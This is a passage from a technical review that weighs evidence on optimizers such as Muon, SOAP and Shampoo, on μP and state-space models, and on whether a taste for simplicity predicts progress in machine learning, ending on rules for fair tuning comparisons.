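*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) also gives a mathematical justification for replacing the singular values with ones. If M is the gradient, a small step −ηO lowers the loss by about η⟨O, M⟩, where ⟨O, M⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The best O depends on how its size is limited. Limiting the sum of its squared entries gives ordinary gradient descent. Limiting its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, to 1 gives UVᵀ, so Muon is steepest descent under the spectral norm. With this limit, a step cannot change the layer's output by more than η times the length of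 the input.

In the example, ⟨O, M⟩ is 10 for Muon, the sum of the singular values. Dividing M by 9 also meets the limit but gives only 9.1. The difference is far larger when a matrix has many weak directions. With one singular value of 9 and 999 of 1, ⟨O, M⟩ is 1,008 for Muon and 120 for the scaled gradient.

Shampoo produces the same result if it uses only the current gradient, so that L is GGᵀ and R is GᵀG. The fourth roots of L and R then each divide every singular value s of G by √s, which makes every singular value 1. SOAP stays closer to the original Shampoo. It uses L and R to find a better set of coordinates, rotates the gradient into them, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.

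### How well the gain holds up

The benchmark by Wen, Hall and colleagues left some doubt about Muon, because its advantage over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that weight decay caused this drop. Modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling every weight in a matrix often changes little, and mainly the matrix's direction matters. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay keeps the matrix small, and so indirectly controls how fast it turns.

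Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly. If u is the step that Muon or Adam proposes, r is the matrix's initial size and N(X) means X divided by its size, the update is:

W ← r · N(W − ηr · N(u))

Hyperball keeps each matrix at its initial size, and η sets how far the matrix turns. On models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, measured in tokens, and the speedup grew with longer training.

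Hyperball did not help Muon everywhere. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Muon took 3,325 steps with or without it and reached almost the same loss, 3.278 and 3.279. Hyperball cut Adam's steps from 5,625 to 4,875 and slightly lowered its final loss, but Adam still needed far more steps than Muon. On a model with 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so uneven tuning might explain part of the gap.

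Apte also blames constant weight decay and proves that it can keep Muon from reaching the best weights. Muon's step never has a spectral norm above 1, so a weight decay of λ eventually confines the weights' singular values to at most 1/λ. Apte therefore reduces the decay along with the learning rate. On a model with 932 million weights, this version reached standard Muon's best loss in 30% fewer steps. But both versions used the same settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, and standard Muon might have done better with a different value.

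The largest comparison comes from Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion weights on 1 trillion. They did not tune Muon's learning rate separately, but used a formula that matches the typical size of its updates to AdamW's. These are some of the resulting benchmark scores:

| Benchmarks | 30 billion, AdamW (%) | 30 billion, Muon (%) | 72 billion, AdamW (%) | 72 billion, Muon with doubled batch (%) |
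|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon did at least as well as AdamW in nine of the ten comparisons, though several gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The exception was mathematics on the larger model, where AdamW led by one of the larger gaps, so a lower training loss did not guarantee better results on every task.

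Muon's advantage is much clearer with large batches, which let developers spread training over more chips. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, trained a model with 124 million weights on a fixed amount of text and retuned the learning rate for each batch size. When they raised the batch from 0.5 to 2 million tokens, AdamW's loss rose from 3.370 to 3.956, while Muon's rose only from 3.313 to 3.384.

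The gain also extends beyond language. Schaipp (2025), in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, trained a small diffusion model to reproduce simulated fluid flows. Muon and SOAP ended with a loss 18% below AdamW's, and AdamW could not match them even with twice as many passes through the data. Muon and SOAP took 1.45 and 1.72 times as long per pass, so AdamW's doubled run also took more time than theirs. Results were less favorable for larger image models, with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

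A more serious objection concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a particular task. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights, some with Muon and others with AdamW. They then fine-tuned each model and measured how well it learned the new task and how much it forgot. The Muon models consistently had lower loss before fine-tuning, but after enough pretraining text, the AdamW models had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When the new task was mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon on this trade-off at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest.

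If that trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for nearly every large model, since developers usually train on more than ten tokens per weight and then fine-tune. However, a model with 600 million weights is tiny by current standards, and developers with far larger models have chosen Muon. DeepSeek reports that it used Muon for most parts of DeepSeek-V4 because the model learned faster and more stably, but kept AdamW for some parts, including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

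These decisions show that Muon works at the largest scales and that developers with a lot of money at stake consider it worth using, but they don't show how much it helps. The same guide repeats the claim that Muon needs about half as many steps as AdamW, a figure that Wen, Hall and colleagues had traced to a baseline whose learning rate was too low.

### Whether the theory explains the gain

If Muon works because it is steepest descent under the spectral norm, optimizers that follow this rule more closely should do better. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* They trained a language model with 162 million weights and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and two fading rates separately for each optimizer. They also recorded the ratio of each update's largest singular value to its average singular value, which would be 1 if the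 optimizer followed the rule exactly.

| Optimizer | Largest singular value relative to average | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | About 12 | 2.982 |
| Muon | Close to 1 | 2.964 |
| SOAP, new coordinates every 100 steps | 2 to 3 | 2.946 |
| SOAP, new coordinates every 10 steps | 2 to 3 | 2.939 |

Muon made the singular values of its updates almost equal and beat Adam, but SOAP evened them out only loosely and did better still. Running more Newton–Schulz iterations in Muon did not close the gap. Evening out the singular values therefore seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation.

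Frans and colleagues think that the missing ingredient is variance adaptation, which means taking smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. In a simplified version of Adam, the size of a weight's step is proportional to:

1 / √(1 + s²/ḡ²)

Here ḡ is the weight's average recent gradient and s² is the variance around it. The factor is close to 1 when the gradient is steady and falls to 0.32 when s is three times as large as ḡ. SOAP makes this adjustment. Muon does not, but adding it to Muon, in a variant called AdaMuon, lowered the loss from 2.964 to 2.950, almost as large an improvement as Muon's over Adam.

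Yu and colleagues tested many of the same optimizers and found much less benefit from AdaMuon. It improved on Muon by only 0.002 to 0.007 on models with 124 to 760 million weights, while Muon improved on AdamW by 0.041 to 0.057. Their results do confirm SOAP's lead over Muon:

| Weights | AdamW loss | Muon loss | SOAP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| 350 million | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
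| 760 million | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |
| 1.56 billion | 2.637 | 2.608 | 2.595 |

At the smallest size, SOAP's lead over Muon is about as large as the standard deviation between seeds. At the largest size, the lead is about twenty times the standard deviation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Plain Shampoo, the optimizer closest to the original theory, did no better than AdamW in this study. Its loss on the smallest model was 3.379, against 3.370 for AdamW, a difference of only about one standard deviation between seeds. Frans and colleagues had found Shampoo clearly ahead of Adam, at 2.963 against 2.982, when they recalculated its matrix roots every ten steps, but training failed when they did so every hundred steps. Shampoo seems to depend heavily on such details, and combining its coordinates with Adam, as SOAP does, works much more reliably.

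Changing Muon's central step can also improve it. *HTMuon* (2026) leaves the singular values somewhat unequal and reports perplexity 0.98 lower than Muon's on a model with 135 million weights. *Muon^p* (2026) raises the singular values to a fractional power instead of setting them all to 1, and this worked better than Muon for fine-tuning.

Theory has been more successful at explaining which parts of SOAP are necessary. Yu and colleagues start from the last layer of a network, which turns its input x into a probability pᵢ for each possible token. The curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change, splits exactly into an input part and an output part:

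H = xxᵀ ⊗ (diag(p) − ppᵀ)

The operation ⊗ combines two small matrices into a large one. The output part has entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpₖ elsewhere. If 10,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.0001, the diagonal entries are about 10,000 times as large as the others. The output coordinates are then nearly independent, so SOAP should gain little from rotating them.

The experimental results are consistent with the mathematics. SOAP's loss was 3.295 with both rotations, 3.302 with only the input rotation, and 3.322 with only the output rotation. Frans and colleagues had already found by experiment that the input side matters most, so the mathematics explained a known result instead of predicting a new one. But it helped Yu and colleagues justify a version of SOAP that stores half as much and, on their 760-million-weight model, takes about half as long per step.

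Li and colleagues have a theory of why Muon's models forget more after long pretraining. They measure how safely a model prefers the right answer by subtracting the average score of the wrong answers from the score of the right one, then dividing by the spread of the wrong answers' scores. A small change to the model is less likely to overturn the answer if this ratio is high. In a simplified network that memorizes pairs of items, they prove that gradient descent overtakes Muon as the number of pairs grows, and that its ratio approaches 3π/8 times Muon's, an advantage of about 18%. The proof covers only a single training step and uses gradient descent in place of AdamW. However, their language models showed the same pattern, with Muon's ratio higher after short pretraining and AdamW's higher after long pretraining.

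### Mathematics that removes knobs

Some theory is useful because it replaces a search for good settings. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, and tuning a very large network directly is too expensive. In 2021, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues introduced maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for carrying settings over from a small network to a large one.

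The main idea takes only a little arithmetic. Each output of a layer is a sum over its n inputs:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

Before training, a layer's weights are random, so the positive and negative terms in the sum over its n inputs partly cancel, and the sum grows like √n. Dividing the initial weights by √n keeps the output at a reasonable size. During training, Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η in whichever direction helps, so the effects add up instead of canceling, and the output changes by about ηn. If the layer becomes twice as wide, the same learning rate has twice the effect, so the learning rate for such layers should be proportional to 1/n.

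The full theory covers networks of unlimited width and gives a rule for each type of layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-weight model and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The larger model beat the published scores for that version, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the training.

The learning rates that Yu and colleagues selected give a rough check on the 1/n rule, which made their search much smaller but didn't remove the need for it. Their three smaller models have standard GPT-2 widths of 768, 1,024 and 1,280. AdamW's best rate on the smallest was 0.0019, so the rule predicts about 0.0014 and 0.0011 for the other two. They started their searches near these predictions and selected 0.0011 and 0.00085, about a quarter lower. For SOAP, the rule predicts 0.0014 on the middle model, but they selected 0.0033 together with a much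 lower weight decay.

Hyperball also makes learning rates easier to transfer. Wen and colleagues varied the depth of a narrow network from 4 to 512 layers. AdamW's best learning rate varied by a factor of about 3, and Muon's by about 4. With Hyperball, both varied by a factor of only about 1.4.

Learning-rate-free methods try to avoid even the search on a small model. For convex problems, the ideal learning rate depends on the distance D from the starting weights θ₀ to the best ones. Nobody knows D in advance, but convexity gives a lower bound that a program can calculate as it trains:

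D ≥ Σ gᵢ · (θ₀ − θᵢ) / ‖Σ gᵢ‖

Here θᵢ and gᵢ are the weights and the gradient at step i. If the weights keep moving in a useful direction, the bound grows, and the method raises its learning rate. The optimizer Prodigy combines a weighted form of this bound with Adam.

Schaipp tested Prodigy on the fluid-flow model. Within a few passes through the data, Prodigy raised its learning rate to 0.0006, reasonably close to the best rate Schaipp had found for AdamW by searching. Its final loss was slightly worse than AdamW's at that best rate and roughly matched AdamW's at the second-best. The samples from the trained model also looked about as good. Prodigy removes only one setting to tune, though, and Schaipp still had to tune its weight decay and choose a schedule for reducing the learning rate.

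ScheduleFree removes the learning rate schedule, but the learning rate itself must still be set. It almost matched AdamW's loss, but its samples were worse. Reducing the learning rate at the end of training improved some of them, which suggests that the schedule had a benefit that the loss did not measure.

### From S4 to Mamba

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of comparing them. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary h of fixed size. They borrow their equations from control engineering:

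h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), y(t) = C h(t)

Here x is the input, y is the output, and the matrix A controls how the summary h changes over time. With a random A, early inputs either fade from h or swamp everything else in it. In 2020, Albert Gu and colleagues derived a matrix that makes h store the best polynomial approximation of the whole input so far. In a test on handwritten digits, with the model reading one pixel at a time, replacing a random A with the derived one raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

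The derived matrix was hard to compute with. S4, which Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in 2021, splits the matrix into a small correction and a part that becomes diagonal in suitable coordinates, then uses several results from linear algebra to process long inputs quickly. Given an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels, S4 could detect whether a path connected two points, a task on which earlier models had done no better than chance.

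Most of this machinery turned out to be unnecessary. In 2022, Ankit Gupta, Gu and Jonathan Berant dropped the correction and used a diagonal A, with about the same accuracy. Each entry of the summary then evolves independently:

hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ

Another version that year, S4D, needed only two lines of code for its main calculation. These diagonal models still took their starting values from the derived matrix or approximations to it. In 2023, Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which lets a and b depend on the current token, so the model can retain one word and discard the next. In their tests of a selective model of this kind, random starting values worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

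The derivation showed that a fixed-size summary could handle very long inputs, and later researchers found easier ways to achieve this. Some large language models now include Mamba layers. The 30- and 72-billion-weight models of Khona and colleagues, for example, combine them with the attention layers of a transformer.

Muon can train Mamba models too, though not every part of them benefits. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports that using Muon for one group of matrices lowered the final loss from 2.903 to 2.885 in a model with 130 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens. The improvement shrank as training went on. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW worked better for Mamba's small convolution filters, which are not ordinary matrices that turn one layer's output into the next layer's input.

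### Long derivations and short algorithms

In some successful methods, the elaborate mathematics appears only in the derivation, and the resulting algorithm is short. Muon's update, for example, takes about ten lines and uses only ordinary matrix operations. The 1/n rule and the diagonal state-space models are also short. S4's original algorithm was elaborate, and it became short only after other researchers removed much of the mathematics. Shampoo and SOAP are short on paper, but they need matrix roots or rotations that take a lot of computation and can become unstable.

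Khona and colleagues ran into this problem when they scaled up SOAP. The standard program saves time by updating its coordinates only every few steps, and it leaves the newest gradient out of the calculation. This caused temporary trouble on a model with 621 million weights, and training broke down on one with 8 billion. They had to update the coordinates at every step and include the newest gradient.

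A short formula can also be hard to run on many chips. AdamW treats each weight separately, so developers can divide the weights among chips however they like. Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, and Khona and colleagues had to write a new system for distributing them. Mamba also needed custom code to run fast on graphics chips.

Each of these derivations starts from something the usual method neglects. Adam does not use the matrix structure of the weights, a fixed learning rate does not account for how updates add up across a wide layer, and a random state-space matrix wastes limited room in the model's summary of past inputs. The theorems rest on assumptions that real networks violate, such as convexity or unlimited width, so they could suggest a method but not prove that it would work. Researchers still had to run experiments, and they often changed the method afterwards.

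A sound derivation can also lead to an optimizer that is hardly worth using. Frans and colleagues tested PSGD, which learns its own matrix transformation by gradient descent. It needed at most 5% fewer steps than Adam to reach the same loss, but took 4.8 times as long to run.

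## Whether a taste for simplicity predicts progress

Premise 5 is that simple methods last, so a researcher who prefers them will be better at picking out the work that matters. The retests of simple baselines cannot settle this because they covered methods that were already well known. To test it, researchers would have to predict which work will matter and later check whether they were right.

### What a test would need

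Suppose a panel had reviewed 1,000 new methods in 2016 and labeled each one simple or elaborate before anyone knew which would succeed. Ten years later, other people would count the successes in each group, using a measure of progress the panel had chosen in advance.

To tell whether simplicity predicts success, we have to count the methods that failed as well as those that became famous. Suppose ten of the 1,000 methods became famous, and eight of the ten were simple. If 800 of the 1,000 were simple, then 1% of the simple methods and 1% of the elaborate ones became famous, so simplicity didn't predict success. If only 400 were simple, the rates are 2% and 0.33%, so simple methods were six times as likely to become famous. The list of famous methods is the same in both cases. The success of dropout and residual connections therefore proves little unless we also know how many equally simple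 methods failed.

Methods have to be labeled simple or elaborate early, because successful methods tend to get simpler. S4 relied on difficult linear algebra in 2021, but its diagonal successors needed two lines of code a year later. Anyone who labels state-space models today will probably count their success as evidence for simplicity.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a taste for simplicity predicts progress. People argue from history instead, and the closest evidence comes from a few recorded forecasts and some retests that counted failures.

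### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the long run, because computing keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats today's computing power as fixed will try to improve a program by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but later the gains level off, and the added knowledge makes the method harder to scale up. Methods based on search and learning then overtake it.

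Sutton gives four examples. A program using deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with self-play succeeded at Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models, which estimate the probabilities of sequences of sounds from recordings, beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges.

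Sutton says little about simplicity in "The Bitter Lesson". He uses the word "simpler" once, to describe a chess program that also needed special hardware. He says that human knowledge tends to complicate methods, but edge detectors are simple and were still replaced by deep learning, while hidden Markov models involve a fair amount of probability theory and outperformed speech recognition methods built on human knowledge. He also tells readers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. Muon uses more mathematics than AdamW but builds in no knowledge of language, so nothing in the essay counts against it.

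The 2022 forum post that supplied part of premise 1 describes a similar case in computer vision, in which the mathematical approach did worse. In the 1980s, researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, control theory and optimization. They had largely completed the geometric analysis by the 1990s, yet computers still could not recognize objects reliably. Learning from data eventually solved that problem. The post calls this "overtheorizing" and says that nobody needs differential geometry to build a mail delivery robot. Programs do still use the geometry to work out the shape of a scene from several photographs. The post also notes that progress in object detection stalled for a year or two before deep learning restored the earlier rate of improvement, so the older methods had been advancing about as fast until the stall.

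These histories also leave out how long the winning methods took to succeed. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point out that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989. It differed mainly in size, because graphics cards had made it possible to train 60 million weights instead of 10,000. A researcher who backed neural networks in 1989 had to wait 23 years to be proved right. In the early 2000s, support vector machines were easier to train and more popular, and they came with attractive mathematical guarantees. Even if a taste for simplicity correctly predicts which methods will succeed over 25 years, it may not help a researcher choose a project for the next three.

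### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He summarizes Sutton as saying that more computation and less built-in knowledge always win. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), Brooks objected that search and learning succeeded only because people designed them well.

KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) illustrates this with convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A layer that turns one 32-by-32 image into another needs about a million weights if every input connects to every output, but only nine if it uses a convolution with a 3-by-3 filter. The convolution needs fewer weights because people built in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears.

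Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems build in, although he also lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should leave out. He gives no general rule for which assumptions to keep. Later work partly supports him, because vision transformers dropped much of what convolution assumes and still matched or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images. Convolution's assumptions remain useful when there is less data.

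*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that most advances came from inventing structures that can use more computation, not from the computation itself. It notes that the computing needed to match AlexNet had been falling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports a 44-fold reduction, which cheaper chips cannot explain because the paper counts arithmetic operations, not dollars. Sutton could reasonably answer that these structures are the general methods he recommends, but that would make his lesson hard to refute, since almost any structure that wins can be called general afterwards.

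Language models are a hard case for the bitter lesson. Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that they work because of the scale of human data and not just computation. She quotes Sutton as unsure whether they are an example of the lesson, since they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. If Sutton can't say whether the field's biggest success fits his lesson, other people will struggle to use it for forecasting.

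### Mathematics as a way to narrow the search

The argument for mathematics is that it can reduce expensive trial and error. Ten yes-or-no design choices give 1,024 combinations, and a theory that settles five of them leaves 32. On a small network, a researcher could try all 1,024. But the AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the cost of training runs had gone from $1 million to $100 million, and at that price even 32 attempts are too expensive. Developers have to predict good choices from smaller runs, as maximal update parametrization lets them do for learning rates.

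Convolution is an example of how theory can narrow a search. A linear layer that treats every position in the same way must provably be a convolution, ignoring complications at the edges of the image. The researcher no longer has to search through other arrangements of weights, though the proof does not show that treating every position alike is a good idea.

A bad formula can lead developers to search in the wrong place. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a formula that told developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla team found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to model size. Others traced Kaplan's error partly to the use of small models and a warmup period of fixed length. Correcting the balance between text and model size required no new method, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*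 (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing, if developers had been following the old formula.

When accepting an award at NeurIPS in 2017 for a ten-year-old paper, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that sticking to methods with a theory was like looking for lost car keys under a street light. That is a fair criticism of researchers who study only what they can prove. It applies less well to work like Shampoo, a method that came from theory and that other people then tested on real networks.

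### Three claims from 2022

The 2022 post is useful because it recorded some judgments. It said theory had not yet produced "action-relevant insights" about deep learning, and gave convex optimization as an example of an outdated line of research with no sign of a comeback. It also suggested that reinforcement learning was about to be transformed.

The remark about theory was already doubtful when the post appeared, because maximal update parametrization existed by then. It looks worse now that developers train very large models with Muon. Theory can provide useful insight even though it explains only part of Muon's advantage and, as a defender of the remark could argue, experiments contributed most.

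The dismissal of convex optimization also looks mistaken now. The field's guarantees do not cover neural networks, but its ideas have been useful for training them. Shampoo came out of the field, and Muon, which is closely related to Shampoo, was starting to displace AdamW by August 2025, according to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

The forecast about reinforcement learning did best. The post called the methods unwieldy because they needed careful tuning of many settings, and noted that large models had not yet changed the area. Since then, developers have combined reinforcement learning with pretrained language models. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, this worked partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start, so training no longer had to produce useful behavior from nothing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining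 progress is mostly data*, attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

That forecast is also the closest of the three to premise 5, since it treated heavy tuning as a sign that methods would soon be replaced. The replacement was only partial. GRPO modifies PPO, which dates from 2017, and researchers still disagree about how to set GRPO's options. The post also gave no date or measure of success. Three remarks are too few to judge anyone's taste, but the two that fared badly were the only ones that dismissed mathematics.

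### Which changes to the transformer transferred

Retests of many methods at once come closer to a proper test because they include the failures. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in the same code with the same training settings. Only about five gave a meaningful improvement. Poor tuning could explain some of the failures, so the researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for one of the changes, and it still did worse in 23 of them.

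Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes. They describe 20 modifications, but one of the 20 is the unmodified baseline. They trained each version with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks. To measure chance variation, they trained the baseline with three seeds, which gave a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between. These are some of the results, in percentage points relative to the baseline:

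| Change | What it does | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Ignores tokens that would get less than average attention | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Moves some of the steps that rescale signals | +0.7 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the numbers that attention compares | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| HyperConnections | Adds parallel channels between layers | −2.0 | Failed to train |
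| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently of the others | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Even if none of the 19 changes made any difference, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. HybridNorm then broke down at 3 billion weights with all three seeds.

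Even the Softpick result is less certain than this suggests, because an estimate of chance variation from three runs is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds and ran a test that accounts for this uncertainty. The p-value was 0.0053, but correcting for 19 comparisons raises it to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results at the larger size, however, are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though all were compared with the same single baseline run, and an unlucky run would have made every change look better than it was.

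The table gives premise 5 little support, although Zhao and colleagues did not sort the changes by simplicity. Softpick and sigmoid attention each replace one short formula with another, yet at 1.2 billion weights softpick had the best score and sigmoid attention had by far the worst.

The choice of measure also matters. Sigmoid attention's validation loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, so ranking methods by loss would have made a disastrous change look nearly harmless.

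Every version in the study used settings designed for the standard transformer, which probably favored the baseline. The study's version of HyperConnections also left out part of the original design. Some of the changes may therefore have failed because of how they were tested, and the study does not show how they would perform if each were tuned separately.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

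Another approach is to measure how much computing each innovation saved. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing has a gain of 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed published models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where this progress came from by removing innovations from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the gains were less than a factor of 2, and they overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9.

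They found the missing gains in changes whose benefit grows with scale. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−α) for an old method and as C^(−β) for a new one, where C is the amount of computing and β is larger than α. The new method's gain is then proportional to:

C^(1 − α/β)

If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, the exponent is 0.2. Two methods that tie in a small experiment would then differ by a factor of 16 at a million times the compute.

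Gundlach and colleagues measured a difference of this kind between LSTMs and transformers. Their extrapolation to 2023 gives a gain of a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers. That switch and the correction of Kaplan's formula, which contributed a factor of 3.7, together account for 88% of their total gain of 3,360 on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate extrapolates a very long way, from transformers with at most 29 million weights. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, with almost the same share, 89%, coming from the two big changes. Ho and colleagues had found little sign that innovations changed the exponents, but they fitted a formula to published models that differed in many ways at once. The controlled experiment seems better suited to detecting such a change, even if the exact multiplier is unreliable.

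If progress is this concentrated, someone who prefers simple methods could be right about dozens of small improvements and still miss the one that matters. It is not obvious whether they would have favored the transformer in 2017. It was simpler than the LSTM because it had no running memory, but its computation grows with the square of the text's length. There are only two decisive changes to test a rule against, so any rule that happens to fit both will seem impressive.

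Much of the progress came from better data rather than better methods. Patel and Han combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public training datasets from the same years. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the figure for recipes excludes the switch to transformers, which was the biggest change in the other study.

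They used small models, tuned little beyond the learning rate, and tested mostly with easy multiple-choice questions. They also suggest that data quality may matter less for large models, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says that most of the gain may come from data, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

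### Benchmarks, money and scale

Benchmarks became popular partly because expert taste had failed. Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded AI from the 1960s to the 1980s by trusting a small group of eminent researchers. Some DARPA managers could not assess the work and judged talks by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". After researchers fell short of their promises, the agency introduced contests judged by a single score. In the first speech contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model, a type of model linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based system. It won decisively the next year.

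Benchmarks also displaced other values, including one kind of simplicity that mathematicians had defended in the 1990s. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory treated good prediction as a trade-off with a model's complexity, so it favored models no more flexible than the data justified. Deep networks with millions of weights then won on accuracy, and someone who judged simplicity by the number of weights would have wrongly expected AlexNet to lose.

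After 2013, research on neural networks grew very rapidly while publication on other approaches stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. They attribute it partly to benchmarks, since the safest way to set a record is to adjust the model that holds the current one, and partly to large technology companies, which had the data and computing power to scale up. An anonymous scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance", because it guaranteed improvement.

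The historical record is hard to interpret because rich laboratories prefer methods that scale and can also afford to tune them. Suppose there are 100 scalable methods and 100 others, and that each has a 10% chance of success if a rich laboratory backs it and a 1% chance otherwise. If rich laboratories back 80 of the scalable methods and 20 of the others, about eight scalable methods and three others will succeed. Scalable methods will look almost three times as promising, even though the two kinds are equally good.

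Controlled experiments remove only part of this bias. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates for both LSTMs and transformers, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, since the field spent years learning how to scale transformers and has published little on scaling LSTMs. Similarly, a 2025 study found only a very small gap between plain gradient descent and Adam for training transformers when the settings were right, although researchers had long thought gradient descent inherently worse.

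The companies also choose which results to publicize. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 benchmarks, 63% of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. A panel judging forecasts by those announcements would often lack a common score.

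## Rules for a fair comparison

A method's score depends on how many configurations its developers tried, how they chose among them and which resources they counted. Researchers have proposed rules for controlling, or at least reporting, these choices, and conferences have added their own. Most of these rules remove one source of unfairness but leave others.

### Plotting the score against the tuning budget

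A single best score hides the number of tries behind it. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that authors publish a curve of the best validation score they would expect after one try, two tries and so on. Suppose an author has trained a method with N random configurations and sorted the validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. The expected best score from n tries is approximately:

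Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The part in brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed.

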